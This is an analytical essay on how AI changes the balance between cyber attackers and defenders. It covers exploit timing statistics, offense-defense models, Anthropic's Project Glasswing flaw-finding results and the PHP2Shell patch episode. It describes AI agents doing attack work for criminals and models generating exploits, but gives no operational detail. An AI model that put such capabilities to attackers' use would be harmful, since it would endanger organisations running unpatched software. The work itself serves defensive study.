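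*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, by the security writer Miessler (2026), introduced a public tracker that tries to count all attacks involving AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 27 reported attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out attack work itself in none of the 2024 attacks, 13 of those in 2025 and 79 of those in 2026. The tracker counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder. It also includes frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which don't exploit software flaws. The share of attacks in which AI did attack work itself is more informative than the total, because extra attention alone wouldn't obviously raise it from 16% to 45% in a year.

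### Why attackers now arrive before the patch

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, argues in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that AI tools have broken the traditional patch cycle. It cites an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that exploitation has moved from an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 to seven days before it.

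An attack ten days before the patch counts as minus ten, so a single very early attack can pull the whole average below zero. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after their patches, and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 5 - 115}{10} = -7$$

although nine of the ten patches came first. The median, the middle value, is plus five days. CERT-EU takes Mandiant's figure to mean that exploitation typically happens before a patch exists, which doesn't follow from a mean.

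The fall also came too early for AI to explain most of it. Mandiant's average was already down to five days for flaws exploited in 2023, and the average of minus seven days is from 2025. Even in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview later produced 181. AI may have helped with easier flaws in 2025, but Google Cloud does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

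Other changes explain the fall better. Google Cloud connects it with spies' growing interest in routers and remote-access devices, which usually can't run the software that would detect an intruder. Several groups also now use the same flaw, and an average based on first use reflects only the earliest. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch and three more did afterwards. Better tracing of old break-ins will also lower the figure, even if attackers don't change.

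Criminals have also become much faster by organising themselves better. In 2022 a gang that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it to another gang. By 2025 the median handover took 22 seconds, because the first gang often installs the second gang's tools during the break-in.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* instead measures the time until a flaw enters CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Rapid7, a security firm, also counted newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation: 7 in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The count had grown tenfold by 2024, when AI was still doing little of the attacking. These figures show that defenders were already short of time before capable models arrived, but they can't show how much time AI has taken away since.

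### Is skill what holds attackers back?

A sceptic can argue that skill was never the main constraint. An attacker also needs a reason to attack, a way in and a way to make money from the attack. Only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, and 11% began with a phone call that tricked somebody. Anthropic found that most intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment for it, began with stolen credentials. People still chose the victims and collected the money. FunkSec, CERT-EU's example of a gang with little technical skill, became the world's most prolific ransomware group using largely AI-written tools, but stayed there only briefly.

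The sceptic could also cite Martin (2026), who wrote on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Part of this argument is right. Anthropic itself says that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. A lower cost is still enough to make new targets profitable. Suppose that breaking into a small firm costs a criminal $5,000 in labour and brings in $3,000 on average, so the criminal leaves small firms alone. If AI cuts the labour cost to $500, each break-in makes an average profit of $2,500, even though the criminal is no better at collecting money than before.

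AI also helps attackers gain access. After breaking into one software provider, a ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from India's national response team that attackers are abusing trusted business processes to trigger payments directly. The need to make money never constrained spies and hacktivists.

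The rise that the NCSC reported in November weakens the argument from missing attacks, but doesn't refute it. A rise in AI-assisted attacks could partly be due to existing attackers switching tools, which might hardly change the number of victims. On present evidence, AI mainly raises the number of attempts ($N$ in the basic sum). There is less evidence that it raises the harm from each successful attack. More attempts are worse for small organisations, which used to be unprofitable to attack, than for large ones that attackers always wanted to reach.

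### Signs that uplift is rising

The total number of victims, whether or not attackers used AI, is the main number to watch. If AI's share of attacks approaches 100% while the total stays on its old trend, attackers have changed tools and gained little. If the total grows faster than before, AI is probably adding attacks that would not otherwise have happened, especially if the new victims are firms that attackers would have ignored as too small in 2024.

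If AI is helping unskilled attackers, we would expect to see operators who make beginners' mistakes and still complete intrusions that used to need experts. Some of this is already visible. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate who ran a large credential-stealing operation also exposed his own server's address and the passwords to some of his tools. Among 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that dangerous users differed from the rest in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

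Investigators can compare a skilled group's victims per operator before and after it adopts AI. If a group slows down when an AI developer bans it, it was gaining something from the model. Free tools make the second test harder to run, because a banned group can switch to another tool. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub had removed the framework. The removal clearly didn't stop Artex from spreading, though a control panel isn't proof of an attack and some may belong to security testers.

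At the top end, the clearest sign would be a confirmed attack on a well-defended organisation through a flaw that AI had found and nobody had patched. Another sign would be frameworks that are no longer noisy, since the NCSC's reassurance about detection depends on that noise.

The average time to exploit will be a poor guide to AI's effect unless investigators separate flaws first attacked before the patch from those first attacked afterwards. If attackers are using AI to turn patches into exploits, the average for the second group should fall from days to hours. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use, which Rapid7 put at 0.8% for 2025, could also mislead. Disclosures have more than doubled in 2026, so that share could fall even while attackers exploit more flaws than ever.

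## Estimating who finds and fixes flaws first

A flaw that AI finds is useful to an attacker only if defenders haven't already fixed it. Both sides now search the same code with similar tools, so much of the danger depends on who finds each flaw first and how quickly defenders fix it.

### When both sides search harder

If attackers and defenders both double the effort they put into finding flaws, the two increases usually don't cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used a simple model to show that extra effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

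The model counts the flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Let V be the number of flaws in a system, A the number that attackers have found and D the number that defenders have found. If each side's finds are a random selection, defenders are still unaware of a share (V − D)/V of what the attackers have. Attackers can therefore expect to hold

$$A \times \frac{V-D}{V}$$

flaws that nobody is fixing. For a system with 100 flaws and two equally productive sides, the formula gives:

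| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When each side finds 10 flaws, the two lists hardly overlap and attackers can still use nearly all of theirs, but when each side finds 90, defenders have already fixed most of the flaws on the attackers' list. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Invaders can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half of one.

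AI that makes everyone more productive at finding flaws works like more searching by both attackers and defenders. Whether it helps or hurts security depends on the share of the world's software that defenders have already covered, which nobody knows. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw that a defender finds, so defensive searching barely reduces the supply of flaws available to attackers. The top row of the table shows this situation. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study then available supported him but didn't settle the matter.

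AI weakens Rescorla's argument if it makes the two lists overlap more. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model to find many of the same flaws, which is good for defenders. The duplicate reports that the curl project now receives also suggest more overlap. But attackers can try to avoid the overlap, as they already do with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Public reports show which parts of many open-source programs defenders have fuzzed, and attackers look in the other parts.

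The table also assumes equal effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful half of the result depends on companies investing in defence. If attackers find 90 of the 100 flaws and defenders find 10, attackers have 81 that nobody is fixing. This is a realistic worry for a trailing-edge organisation, which usually can't search its own software and relies on the maker to do it. But some makers have stopped supporting the product or no longer exist.

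Not every contest eventually favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't, because interceptors would interfere with each other long before they closed every gap. Software is like the border wall only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws.

### Whether the flaws can run out

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that the supply of flaws is probably not infinite, but that people have been finding them at a rate consistent with an infinite supply. Chauvin's explanation is that people have examined only a tiny part of the code, which is less discouraging for defenders than a supply that never runs out.

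Fuzzing was meant to search more widely, but someone has to set it up for each program, and it still covers very little of many important ones. An AI model needs much less preparation. Chauvin thinks most severe flaws are easy to spot, but he lists some exceptions: certain memory errors, flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations, and weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. Copy Fail fits his view, but it is only one example. He guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have found most of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. Even if he is right, the remaining flaws could be the hardest to find, which would still leave plenty for a state with patient experts to exploit.

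Meanwhile developers keep adding code, and AI helps them write more of it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out what difference this makes. Their subject is attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics needs only a list of weaknesses that testers find and repair. Suppose that each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given weakness that remains, that repairs work, and that later changes never undo them. If there are V weaknesses at the start, the chance that any are left after t rounds is at most

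$$V(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

If a system has 1,000 weaknesses and each has a 1% chance of being found per round, it takes about 1,150 rounds to be 99% sure of having cleared them all. Doubling the number of weaknesses adds only about 70 rounds, while halving the chance of finding each one doubles the number of rounds needed. The time needed therefore depends much more on how hard the most obscure weaknesses are to find than on how many there are.

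Defenders can eventually rid a system of flaws only if new ones stop appearing. If the system keeps growing, they can eventually fix any particular flaw and still never reach a point where none are left. Fixes must also last, which is hard to ensure because a later update can bring an old flaw back.

Defenders can avoid much of this by checking new code before they release it. If they fix a flaw before release, users don't need a patch and attackers never get a chance to find it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many organisations in the programme already use Mythos Preview for such checks. Machine-checked proofs could give stronger assurance for some programs. Neither method helps with old code already running in hospitals and power stations.

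### Advantages that don't depend on search speed

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then asked how AI would change each one. He concludes that there is no single answer and calls his individual assessments preliminary. Only some of the eighteen arguments have much to do with finding and fixing flaws.

The best argument for defenders is that they control their own systems. They decide which programs to run and which machines to connect, and they can switch off a service they can't secure. They can also search their systems with as much computing power as they can afford. An intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data out to be analysed, and either may set off an alarm. This advantage is smaller in a race for unknown flaws, because an attacker can download open-source code and search it on their own computers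 without risking detection.

Defenders also gain more from sharing what they find than criminals do. When one defender reports a flaw, the repair can protect everyone who uses the program. Criminals who share an exploit risk alerting people who can fix the flaw it relies on.

Attackers need only one way in. Lohn imagines a defender who has dealt with a million possible weaknesses and a much less capable attacker who knows a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has an opening. Like Rescorla's argument, the example assumes that the better searcher misses some of what the weaker one finds. But many break-ins require several weaknesses in a row, and each failed attempt may reveal a technique that the attacker wanted to keep secret.

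Defenders have less room for error than attackers, a less famous argument that may matter more. Companies test patches before installing them, and often need someone's approval, because a faulty update can cause serious disruption, as when one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. An attacker whose exploit crashes can try again. Lohn notes that installing patches has historically taken much longer than writing them, and he expects AI to help defenders more by testing updates than by producing them faster.

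The National Academies forecast that attackers will benefit first, for much the same reason. Their case for a later defensive advantage is that AI systems can constantly check, repair and monitor a network, and that these systems get better the more they know about it. An outsider can't easily get the same knowledge. The National Academies don't say when this advantage might arrive, though they describe the transition as the challenge of the next several years.

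Chauvin is more specific and predicts a difficult period through 2026 and 2027. He expects AI that finds flaws to favour defenders eventually, but thinks AI that writes exploits mostly favours attackers for as long as they have good flaws to exploit. Live intrusions by AI agents could remain a serious problem long after unknown flaws have become scarce. A forecast of who will find and fix flaws first therefore doesn't cover all cyber attacks, most of which still begin in other ways, such as with a stolen password.

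### A worked race for one flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not account for time. In practice, defenders who find a flaw still have to write, test and install a fix, and attackers can find the same flaw in the meantime. A small model, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much this delay matters.

Attackers find a given flaw at rate a per year, defenders find it at rate d, and a fix is in place L years after defenders find it. Attackers find it first with probability a/(a + d). If defenders find it first instead, attackers have L years left, and the chance that they find it in that time is 1 − e^(−aL). The overall chance that attackers get the flaw in time is

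$$\frac{a}{a+d} + \frac{d}{a+d}\left(1-e^{-aL}\right)$$

Suppose attackers find a flaw at a rate of a = 0.1 per year, defenders find it at a rate of d = 0.3 per year, and a fix takes three months (L = 0.25). Attackers then need ten years on average to find the flaw, and defenders need three years and four months. Attackers find the flaw before it is fixed about 27% of the time, and in almost all of those cases they find it before defenders do.

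| Change from the starting point | a | d | L | Attackers get the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Both search ten times faster, and fixes arrive ten times sooner | 1 | 3 | 0.025 | 27% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.1 | 3 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Only attackers search ten times faster | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 82% |

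If both sides search faster by the same factor, attackers are no more likely to find a flaw first, but they are more likely to find it before it is fixed. This is because a fix still takes three months, which is a large fraction of the search time for an attacker who needs only a year to find the flaw. If both sides searched a hundred times faster and fixes still took three months, attackers would find the flaw before it was fixed 94% of the time. AI that speeds up searching but not repair therefore favours attackers, even when defenders have the same AI.

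If fixes speed up as well, the chance returns to 27%, but attackers get their share much sooner. At the original speeds, they get about 9% of the flaws in the first year. With everything ten times faster, they get about 26% in the first year and hardly any afterwards. A fixed stock of old software would therefore go through one very bad year and then become much safer. So AI could favour attackers now and defenders later, even if neither side ever speeds up more than the other.

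The model assumes that each side searches independently and at a constant rate. It also makes three assumptions that favor defenders: they fix everything they find, finding more flaws doesn't make each fix take longer, and attackers learn nothing from published patches, although the Copy Fail patch showed them where to look. Another assumption favors attackers. The model counts a flaw as lost as soon as they find it, even though they still need a working exploit and a victim worth attacking.

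### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing was an attempt to reach the 6% row by letting defenders search much faster before attackers could. Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

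According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because Mozilla owns the code, employs people who know it well and can send fixes directly to users.

Open-source projects often have none of these advantages except the knowledge. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 of them, and its results in May were as follows:

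| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical by the model |
|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or by Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, an improvement on the invented bugs that annoyed maintainers in 2025. But the model exaggerated severity, and only 62% of the checked flaws deserved the rating it gave them. Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 will prove both real and serious.

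Few of these flaws had been patched. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. The share was lower for flaws of all severities combined. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a count of 1,596 reported flaws across 281 projects, of which 97, or 6%, had patches that Anthropic knew about.

The share is low partly because most of these reports were recent, and software developers conventionally get 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies working on their own code did much better. In three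 weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

A queue like this can undo much of a head start, and it is tolerable only while attackers are slower at finding the known, unfixed flaws in it. In the race model, defenders who search ten times faster cut the attackers' chance from 27% to 6%. If the extra discoveries stretch the time to a fix from three months to a year, the chance rises to 12%. If attackers then become ten times faster too, while fixes still take a year, it jumps to 72%.

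On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. The patch counts above are from May, so they show the early backlog rather than its current size.

### Whether attackers lost anything

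A company can find thousands of flaws without hindering attackers, if attackers would never have found or used them. The best evidence comes from Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, who studied what happened to the firms in Project Glasswing from October 2025 to September 2026.

He measured how monthly disclosures of flaws changed at the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, once they had access to the model. He then subtracted the change at firms without access over the same months. The difference is the effect of access, provided that both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which could not join. As a check, he used 26 large firms from other countries, mostly security, software and chip companies, but only until May because some of them may have joined in June. Adding Russian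 firms made no difference because they published so few flaws.

Before the launch, a Glasswing firm published an average of 29 flaws a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, access added about 36 more a month, an increase of roughly 120%. High-impact flaws rose even faster, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase didn't come from trivial flaws. The median time between reserving an official number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't releasing a backlog of old reports either. When Mosk repeated the analysis with a pretend launch a year earlier, he found no effect.

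The size of the increase is less certain than its existence. Compared with the 26 large firms, Mosk estimates an increase of only about 40%, which is barely distinguishable from zero by his standard test. This estimate is lower partly because the comparison stops in May, when Glasswing disclosures were still climbing. But the large firms are probably more like the Glasswing firms than a Chinese router maker is, and they were also searching harder in the spring. The Chinese firms worked under different disclosure rules and had their own AI tools, so the 120% measures what Mythos Preview added compared with weaker AI tools, not compared with no AI.

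Mosk found no queue among published flaws. Using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' discoveries to software makers, he ruled out a slowdown in repairs of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before. But these tests include only flaws that somebody had fixed and published. The thirteen firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 within weeks. Mosk suggests that the real queue may consist of flaws that nobody outside the firms has heard about.

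### The outside researchers

Large software makers pay outside researchers to report flaws, and these researchers now had to compete with Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Researchers didn't give up, since they were as likely as before to report something in a given month.

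If this holds up, Project Glasswing helped companies outside it, because skilled people moved to code that the model hadn't searched. The effect is small, though. Among researchers who had worked mostly on the Glasswing firms' code, the drop is about one flaw per person every two years, and their reports may already have been declining. While these established researchers moved away, so many newcomers arrived that outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

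### Why fewer exploited flaws per hundred isn't fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the lower share isn't a clear win for defenders. Across all the firms, Mosk counts about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

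The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall simply because firms publish more flaws. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, which is 1.4%. If firms then publish 2,200 and attackers still use 14, the share is 0.6%. That fall is nearly as large as the one Mosk measured, even though attackers use just as many flaws as before.

Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication. This too is partly an automatic result of adding thousands of flaws found by scanning. Firms often learn of a flaw already in use because they catch somebody attacking with it, whereas a flaw found by scanning usually has no attack behind it, so adding scanned flaws lowers the share. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", and it also depends on how he measures it. Compared with the Chinese firms, the decline is statistically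 clear after one month but not after three, while compared with the 26 large firms, it is clear after three months but not after one.

Six months is a very short time to look for this effect, so the unchanged count doesn't show that Project Glasswing failed. In the race model, defenders who search ten times faster eventually cut attackers' chance of getting a flaw from 27% to 6%, but in the first six months they only cut it from 4.8% to 4.2%. A fall of that size would remove about five of the 39 exploited flaws that Mosk's monthly average implies for half a year, and random variation could easily move the count by more. Mosk's estimates can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Before the launch, attackers had also already developed many of the exploits they used that summer, so any benefit from finding flaws first should appear later.

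The result is evidence against the common fear that publishing so many flaws would give attackers a list of targets. Relative to the 26 large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures, but the number that attackers used did not rise. Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws they expect to gain the most from.

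Chauvin had reached a similar view of the past. In 2025 software makers and researchers published around 4,000 flaws rated critical, while CISA added about 240 to its list of flaws under attack. He attributes most of that seventeenfold gap to attackers' shortage of time, which AI can now ease. If he is right, the number of exploited flaws should start to catch up with the number that have exploit code. Mosk's three-month comparisons cover only flaws published by June, well before the rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC has seen since September. Mosk could also see only when a software maker published a fix, not whether anyone installed it.

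## Checking whether fixes reach the people who run the software

As with Copy Fail, attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw, and the patch protects only the machines where somebody has installed it. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to keep a flaw's details private until a fixed version exists. That is sensible, but attackers then start studying the flaw on the same day that administrators start installing the fix.

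Let G be the patch gap on a given machine and E the time after the patch before attackers have a working exploit. The machine is then exposed for

$$\max(0,\ G - E)$$

days. In 2017 E could be long. The WannaCry worm, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, about a month passed between the patch and the first public exploit, and anyone who patched in that month was immune.

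If E is 30 days, a firm that takes two weeks to install updates is not exposed. If AI cuts E to one day, the same firm is exposed for 13 days after every serious patch. In Britain, only 32% of businesses have a policy of installing updates within two weeks.

### Where the time goes

| Step | What people have to do | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Reproduce the flaw and judge its severity | Much of the work |
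| Release | Write a fix, accept its side effects and package it | The writing, but not the choice between side effects |
| Testing | Check that the update doesn't break the organisation's own systems | Potentially a lot |
| Scheduling | Get approval and find a time when the service can stop | Very little |
| Restart | Load the new code | Almost nothing, but it is usually quick |

The first two steps come before publication, so they aren't part of the patch gap, but anyone who already knows the flaw can use it throughout.

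Suppose an organisation spends 10 days testing an update and 20 days waiting for approval and a quiet weekend, while attackers need 10 days to build an exploit. The organisation is then exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts both the testing and the exploit-building to one day, the patch gap falls from 30 days to 21, but the organisation is still exposed for 20. To reduce that exposure, its managers have to shorten the wait.

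Organizations also have to know what software they run. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax received a warning about a flaw in its web software and patched within days, but missed one old application. In May, attackers got in through that application and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had found the problem without AI and recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching, but Equifax had not acted on it.

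### PHP2Shell

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the first. PHP limits how much memory each request can use, and a request that hit the limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-built data that PHP later treated as valid. The second flaw let one request use memory left over from another.

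A developer had noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, but nobody could demonstrate an attack. Every proposed fix also had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a structural failure.

AI changed the team's priorities by supplying the missing proof. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem, also on 11 August. Such overlap favours defenders in the race model. The fix immediately became the Foundation's top priority, but the patch took another 71 days, with several people working on it full time.

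The developers used those weeks to give the fix to large hosting companies and distributors in advance, while Cloudflare and others prepared to block attacks. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their official numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake. The next morning, the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix hours before everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study it.

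PHP brought its release forward by a day. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes a developer submitting the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) credits a volunteer with preparing installable packages. Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for such cases, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

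Some attackers hadn't needed the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempt to 17 October. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) advises administrators to investigate earlier attack attempts as well.

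Many organisations chose not to wait for the patch. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Restricting access or going offline protects a machine immediately but guarantees an outage. Operators of industrial equipment that cannot be switched off don't have this option.

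### How much harm it did

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare counted thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day. Attackers reacted quickly, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen an attempt succeed.

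OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded attempts from nine addresses on decoy servers, which researchers put online to attract attackers. The earliest attempt came about 16 hours before the patch, but the decoys were too simple for an attacker to break into. By 26 October attackers had broken into another researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of mass attacks. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst who followed the episode, wrote in its second week that he had seen no evidence of any breach and that the public exploits didn't seem to work. These accounts are hard to reconcile with a headline on Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, which describes the exploit as "ravaging" servers.

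Whittaker credits both luck and the early patching of big hosts. Luck probably deserves more of the credit than it usually gets. Millions of servers and websites were still unpatched on 30 October, and nobody had hacked those en masse either, so fast patching can't be the reason they escaped. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected and that his agency had planned for much faster attackers. One startup still built an exploit in less than a day, so the difficulty didn't stop experts. If the two flaws had been easier to exploit, attackers could have hacked servers en masse despite the same patching effort.

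It is also unclear how fast people patched. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Outside scans can't easily check this, because they rely on the version number that a server reports, and distributors often add a fix to an old version without changing its number. In *PHP2Shell*, sonic0002 (2026) points out that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 machine still reports version 8.3.6, so a scan that goes by the number would count it as vulnerable.

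Even administrators who patched on the first day had more patches to install. Two days after the release, somebody published a related flaw, and its fix was still being prepared four weeks later (Arghire (2026), *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire (2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. Each new patch starts a new patch gap, so an organisation that takes a month to install each one would have been exposed for most of the autumn.

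### Organisations at the trailing edge

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, argues that organisations like this are in much more danger than the usual debate about attackers and defenders implies. Many firms spend little on security because they don't expect an attack. Until recently most of them were right, because there were far more vulnerable firms than skilled attackers, and attackers risked arrest.

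Murphy and Stone argue that poorer targets will lose the protection of not being worth attacking, because AI makes attacks on them worthwhile. Investigators also lose clues such as reused tools and working hours. Attackers exploit patches sooner and can find several similar flaws in one program, so one patch doesn't stop them. A firm that lags in security would still be too slow even if it caught up with today's best practice. Murphy and Stone expect most firms to spend more only after they suffer an attack.

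The evidence for slow patching is weaker than it looks, because a written policy doesn't show how quickly a firm patches. A shop with automatic updates may patch overnight and have no policy, while Equifax had a policy and missed a server. The two main cases, WannaCry and Equifax, show that late patching is expensive, but they don't test the new part of the argument, that cheaper attacks will reach firms criminals used to ignore. WannaCry spread by itself without choosing victims, and Equifax held records that spies would have paid a great deal to get. The recent rise in AI-driven attacks fits that prediction about ignored firms but doesn't confirm it.

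One of their assumptions looks more likely to be true now than when they wrote. Thousands of people run the same free attack framework, so finding it on a victim's network is no longer much help in identifying the attacker.

Another objection is that attackers hold back mainly because they fear a government's response. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is hard to coordinate once many more people can attack, and that attackers misjudge the damage they will cause. The gang suspected of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it hadn't intended to cause widespread shortages.

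The best reply to Murphy and Stone is that many small organisations no longer patch anything themselves. A bakery whose website is hosted by a large company could have received the PHP2Shell fix without anyone at the bakery knowing. Cloudflare's customers had some protection before the patch was public. Phones and laptops update automatically. In these cases a small firm benefits from the work of a very large firm's security team, so AI that makes the large firm faster helps the small one too.

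Murphy and Stone accept that some of this protection reaches small users, but note that many firms also run software of their own. The hosting company can update PHP, but it can't repair a booking system that an amateur wrote in 2014, and the update may break that system. Automatic updates can also spread a faulty patch to everyone at once. So size is a poor guide to which firms get fixes last. A medium-sized manufacturer with its own server and one overworked technician may be in more danger than the bakery.

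### Software that nobody maintains

Some software has no patch to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. Some distributors and volunteers adapt fixes for older versions, but owners have to know these fixes exist. Sanabria adds that PHP is also inside old routers, storage boxes and office appliances, whose owners mostly don't know it is there.

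Faster patching doesn't help these machines. Their owners can replace them, take them off the internet or put a filter in front of them that blocks known attacks. Sanabria considers the appliances low risk if people outside the organisation can't reach them, so disconnecting one may help more than a long search for a patch. A filter takes less work but has to recognise each new variant of an attack. During PHP2Shell, some people suggested switching off one upload feature instead of patching, but a PHP developer replied that upgrading was the only real mitigation (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

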